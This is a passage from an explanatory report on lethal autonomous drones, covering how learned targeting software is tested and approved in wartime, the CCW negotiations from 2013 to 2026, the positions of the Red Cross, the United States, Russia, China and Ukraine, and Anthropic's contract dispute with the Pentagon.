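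A yearly review is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but a hurried update could weaken the tests. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' control over the use of force. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the debate that followed, which centred on whether the existing safeguards were adequate. The update was due by 3 September 2026, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

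Trump's order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), may also improve testing. It gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, which may be classified, and calls for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Standard methods would let officials compare drones, but someone must still run the tests and be willing to report bad results.

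### Approval in wartime

Ukraine's defence ministry admits drones to service through a process called codification, which gives a product a stock number and allows the state to buy it. Wartime rules have shortened this from many months to weeks. Units also fly drones they bought themselves or received from volunteers, and these may never go through codification. No published part of the process appears to test learned functions separately from the rest of the drone. The ministry bans fully autonomous operation, but the ban doesn't show how often the software is wrong in the permitted uses.

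Russia has formal state trials for factory-made weapons, but drones from volunteer workshops, where the Molniya began, can reach the front through shorter procedures. It is not publicly known how long Russia takes to approve a drone with learned recognition, or whether anyone there tests the recognition separately. If Ukrainian officials are right that the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia from May 2026 were trials, Russia was testing its software on an inhabited city.

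Both armies learn from combat whether a drone works, but they learn much less about whether it spares civilians. A unit soon notices if a drone keeps missing tanks. It is unlikely to hear that a drone has hit a farm by mistake, especially behind enemy lines. After the reported test near Chasiv Yar, pilots could use other drones to count bodies and wrecks, but they could not see what the software had marked and rejected.

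### Does waiting cost more lives?

A Ukrainian officer could fairly object that an army under attack may not have time for 3,000 trials without a failure. If new software would save ten soldiers a week, a two-week test means 20 deaths that the software would have prevented, and those deaths matter as much as deaths caused by a faulty drone. The defenders may also fall behind an enemy who doesn't test.

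Delay does cause harm, but that harm has to be compared with the harm a test might prevent. Suppose 20 soldiers would die because of the delay, while a hidden fault would kill 100 civilians before anyone noticed it, and the test would certainly find the fault. Testing then saves lives on balance if the chance of such a fault is above 20%. A chance that high is quite possible for a new network that nobody has tried near civilians. If the fault would kill only five people, even certainty that it existed would not justify losing 20 soldiers.

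An interceptor that chases Shaheds over empty countryside at night is closer to the second case. Its mistakes would usually hit nothing, while each Shahed that gets through may kill people. The risk is greater near an airport, where the same interceptor might mistake a crewed aircraft for a target. The Pentagon is also trying to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a memo from autumn 2026 meant to reform its slow process for buying and fielding them.

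The argument from urgency is much weaker for software that selects people on the ground, because its mistakes harm people who had no say in the decision, often people living under occupation whom the army hopes to liberate. Article 36 has no exception for urgency, but it doesn't set a minimum length for a review. A lawyer and an engineer with good test data could satisfy it better in a few days than a committee could in two years without such data.

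An army can also approve a weapon for limited use. It can let operators use the software as an aid while it collects evidence, or allow the software to select targets only in areas that civilians have left. It can also run the software in the background during ordinary piloted flights, recording what the software would have attacked without letting it act. If 150 crews each did this on ten flights a day, they would collect 3,000 flights in two days. If a civilian was in view on one flight in 20, they would need 40 days to collect 3,000 flights that tested how the software responds to civilians.

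Silent trials test recognition and the decision to attack, but not how the drone would steer. Many flights over the same front in the same weather are not independent tests. Somebody must also watch the recordings, which would take 100 hours for 3,000 flights at two minutes each. Still, an army that flies thousands of drones a day can hardly claim that war prevents testing, because it has more opportunities to test than any peacetime range, provided that it keeps the recordings of flights on which the pilot turned away.

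## What states have agreed about autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none specifies how often such a weapon may attack the wrong object. Governments have discussed a treaty on these weapons since 2013. In November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to draft a text but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members regulate particular weapons by adding protocols, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

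### Eleven principles and three votes

In 2013 the members asked for an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles the group had drawn up.

The principles affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. States should review whether new weapons are lawful, assess risks during design and testing, and keep the weapons from terrorists. Under one principle, policymakers should not attribute human qualities to the technology. Austria, which wants a treaty, and Russia, which doesn't, could both accept this list because it does not specify how much control a person must have over a weapon, or when.

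In 2023 the members told the group to write a "set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document.

Supporters also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. The Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions, another in 2024 by 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions, and a third in 2025 by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions. Russia opposed all three. The United States supported the first two but opposed the third. The full Assembly adopted the third resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), in December. It affirms that human rights law, as well as the law of war, applies to these weapons.

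### What the draft asked of armies

The group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" between sessions. The 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if a person set its target parameters beforehand.

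The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. Most of this restates existing law. For all other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it.

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft asks for | What it leaves to each state |
|---|---|---|
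| Human control | A person assesses the legal obligations, and the army limits the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks | How large an area, and for how long |
| Responsibility | Individuals answer for their decisions through a chain of command, and states investigate incidents | Which records to keep |
| Testing | Armies test weapons, including in realistic simulations, and review them legally | The error rate at which a weapon fails |

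The draft says states "must" ensure individual accountability, but only that they "should" carry out the measures on control and testing.

A state could follow every "should" in the draft and still build a drone that nobody can call off. Under the draft, users should be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" the weapon should have a way to destroy or disable itself. A drone with no antenna and a timer that destroys it after 40 minutes would meet that condition. Another clause restricts autonomous weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, which would have ruled out the Zaporizhzhia strike if the petrol station was civilian.

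### Learned behaviour and retraining

The draft's definition depends on what a weapon does, so it covers weapons that learned from recorded pilots, learned in a simulator or follow a hand-written rule. The draft's measures address learning much less thoroughly.

Only one clause mentions machine learning. Under it, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would restrain a weapon that keeps learning in use, like Matthias's imaginary Mars rover, but not a network that engineers trained and then left unchanged. It may not affect Russia's Mushtra-E either, because humans intervene by supplying the images and installing the retrained model, and the training changes how the drone recognises a target rather than its mission.

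Under a separate clause, states should review any later modification that has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. But an army can't know whether retraining had such an impact until it has compared the old and new models, and the result depends on which scenes it counts. Suppose the models disagree on 50 of 10,000 stored scenes, and 45 of those 50 are among the 60 scenes that contain a tractor. The new model has then changed its answer on 0.5% of all scenes, but on 75% of the scenes with a tractor.

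In September 2026, In den Bosch told delegates that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous and that the text now used "material" throughout, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An engineer would still not know how many answers must change for the change to count as material.

The December draft has one line on training data, which calls for states to prevent and mitigate unintended bias as far as possible, "including bias in data sets". An archive with thousands of attacks and hardly any called-off approaches has this kind of bias. But the draft doesn't require an army to keep its training data or let anyone inspect it. According to a United Nations transcript of a debate on testing and bias, one delegation said, after a suggestion by the Red Cross, that it could accept the term "representativeness".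 A rule requiring representative data would at least let a reviewer ask why a data set contains no civilians.

Turkey, by contrast, said for the record on 4 September that the final report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. A government that buys a drone trained in another country would therefore depend on the seller's goodwill to see them.

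The draft says that states should consider responsibility across a weapon's entire life cycle, which could include the person who chose the recordings used in it. It does not mention the pilots who were recorded.

### The last two days of the expert group

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair wanted something that all 128 members could accept. His revised draft, presented on 3 September, dropped the paragraph against states making, buying or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum for moving forward.

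Further cuts followed on the last day of the talks, when American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several safeguards removed in a closed meeting, including requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users take ethics into account, and that a person review targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. This account comes from *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a dispatch from China's state news agency that relays a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks.

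China has an interest in publicising this, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the same investigation. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained openly at a preparatory meeting a week later that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

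The group adopted its report by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

The wording on control also changed, from human judgement and control to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

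Before the adoption, In den Bosch read out his understanding that the definition applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers intended. On this reading, Anduril's Altius seems to qualify because it can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided, even if the company expects an operator to approve each attack.

He also explained that "specific group of targets", a phrase that resembles the unclear wording in the American directive, means a group that the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. If they name only a class of object and the system decides which ones to attack, the system is autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel had argued that people have already made the critical judgement once they have determined the specific target, a description that fits terminal guidance well.

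The explanation does not settle the Zaporizhzhia case. Russia could say that its soldiers chose the fuel tanks at one station as a specific group, and Ukraine could reply that the soldiers named a class of object and left the choice to the software. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) asks in its title whether the group reached "consensus without agreement", and the group may have done so on this point.

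### One night in November

Support for negotiations had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 42 states ready to negotiate in September 2025 and more than 70 a year later. By the middle of the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva in November 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

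*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the conference ended. It comes from Lex International, a group that criticises the states opposing negotiations. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority then supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording.

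On Friday night the majority gave up one point after another. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. the proposal on screen was to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

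JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding, and each will still have a veto. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

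Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers might discourage the use of these weapons, but it would not bind Russia, whose army sent drones to Zaporizhzhia.

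### The case for a partial ban

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects are too unpredictable. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. On 3 December, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

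The ethical argument is that a machine should not decide who lives or dies. The practical argument is that, while a tank rarely stops being a military object, a soldier can stop being a lawful target in a second if he raises his hands or collapses from a wound. Software that recognises only "person" cannot detect this change.

The ICRC (2026) would also restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a petrol station, even if army trucks refuel there. The rule would make cases much easier to prove. A prosecutor would not need to show what the attackers believed about army trucks at the station, because a list of target types that included civilian propane tanks would be enough to show that somebody had broken the rule.

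### Why Washington and Moscow prefer existing law

The United States argues that autonomy can protect civilians. In a 2018 paper for the expert group, it pointed to weapons that aim more accurately or disable themselves when they fail, and argued that a ban based on today's machines might prevent better ones. It prefers voluntary commitments, and more than 50 states, including Ukraine, have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that it launched in 2023. American officials also prefer the term "human judgement" to "human control", because a person can exercise good judgement before launch and then let a missile defence system react faster than anyone could.

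Russia's statement to the preparatory meeting in September was more general. Russia said that the law of war already applies fully, that it had heard no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that these weapons have large advantages. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide its form. If each state decides that for itself, almost nothing could count as a breach. If Ukraine's account is right, Russia sent drones with no antenna into a city, and it could still say that the people who loaded the target list had exercised control.

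Both governments have a good point about enforcement. A deliberate attack on a civilian petrol station is already a war crime, and a state that ignores that rule may ignore a new one. But existing law deals poorly with unintended attacks caused by software errors, and a ban could prevent some of these by keeping the weapon off the battlefield.

### What China would ban

China has supported a ban in principle for years, but only on a very small category of autonomous weapons. In papers from 2018 and 2022, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features. These weapons are lethal, act without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped after launch, kill indiscriminately, and learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations.

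China's definition is the only one of these positions that depends on learning, because of its last feature, but a weapon must have all five features to meet it. The positions give very different results when applied to three weapons from Ukraine.

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | China's "unacceptable" category | Existing law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptor that selects Shaheds by itself | Allowed, with limits | Outside | Lawful with proper precautions |
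| The ten quadcopters reported near Chasiv Yar | Banned, because they targeted people | Outside, unless they learned in use | Lawful if they attacked only soldiers who were still fighting |
| The Zaporizhzhia drone | Banned from attacking a civilian fuel tank | Outside, unless it learned in use | Unlawful if the station was civilian and the attackers knew it |

China's ban would thus not cover a weapon that has no radio and runs on a network that was trained and then frozen. A reasonable argument for such a narrow category is that states can more easily agree to ban weapons that nobody yet wants, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. The ban would also not require China to give up anything it is known to use. At the September meeting, China welcomed the expert group's report and said it supported developing rules within the CCW, but did not repeat its definition.

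### Ukraine's rule for itself

Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets, although Mykhailo Fedorov has confirmed tests in Crimea of weapons that select their own targets. The ban is stricter than international humanitarian law, which allows an autonomous weapon if its user can obey the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Ukraine imposed the ban itself and can lift it at any time, but Russian violations don't release Ukraine from the legal rules.

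Ukraine has a serious reason to want the freedom to use drones that attack without an operator's approval. If Russian drones can find and attack targets without a radio link while Ukrainian drones must wait for approval, jamming stops only the Ukrainian ones. Ukraine has already had to decide whether to stay bound by a weapons treaty that Russia had never joined. In 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations under the mine treaty.

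The Red Cross proposal would still allow Ukraine to use interceptors that select which Shahed drones to attack, and drones that find and attack tanks behind a jammed front. Ukraine would have to give up drones that target individual soldiers, because they pose the greatest risk to civilians and surrendering soldiers and their software is the least reliable.

### A supplier refuses

While governments argued over wording, Anthropic, the American maker of the AI model Claude, tried to set a limit by contract. It had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Following Hegseth's order of January 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept every lawful use.

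Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the demand in a public statement on 26 February. He objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, though he wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

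The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation, which kept the company out of Pentagon contracts. Neither provisional ruling decided how far a supplier may restrict what an army does with its software.

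The Pentagon can fairly argue that voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and that a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do. Anthropic can answer that the maker knows best where its model fails, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from another company. The Pentagon did so, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement, which it said also kept humans responsible for the use of force.

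Such a limit works only while an army needs that supplier. Russia's V2U drone reportedly finds its targets with YOLOv5, which anyone can download, running on an Nvidia computer that the company says it doesn't sell in Russia.
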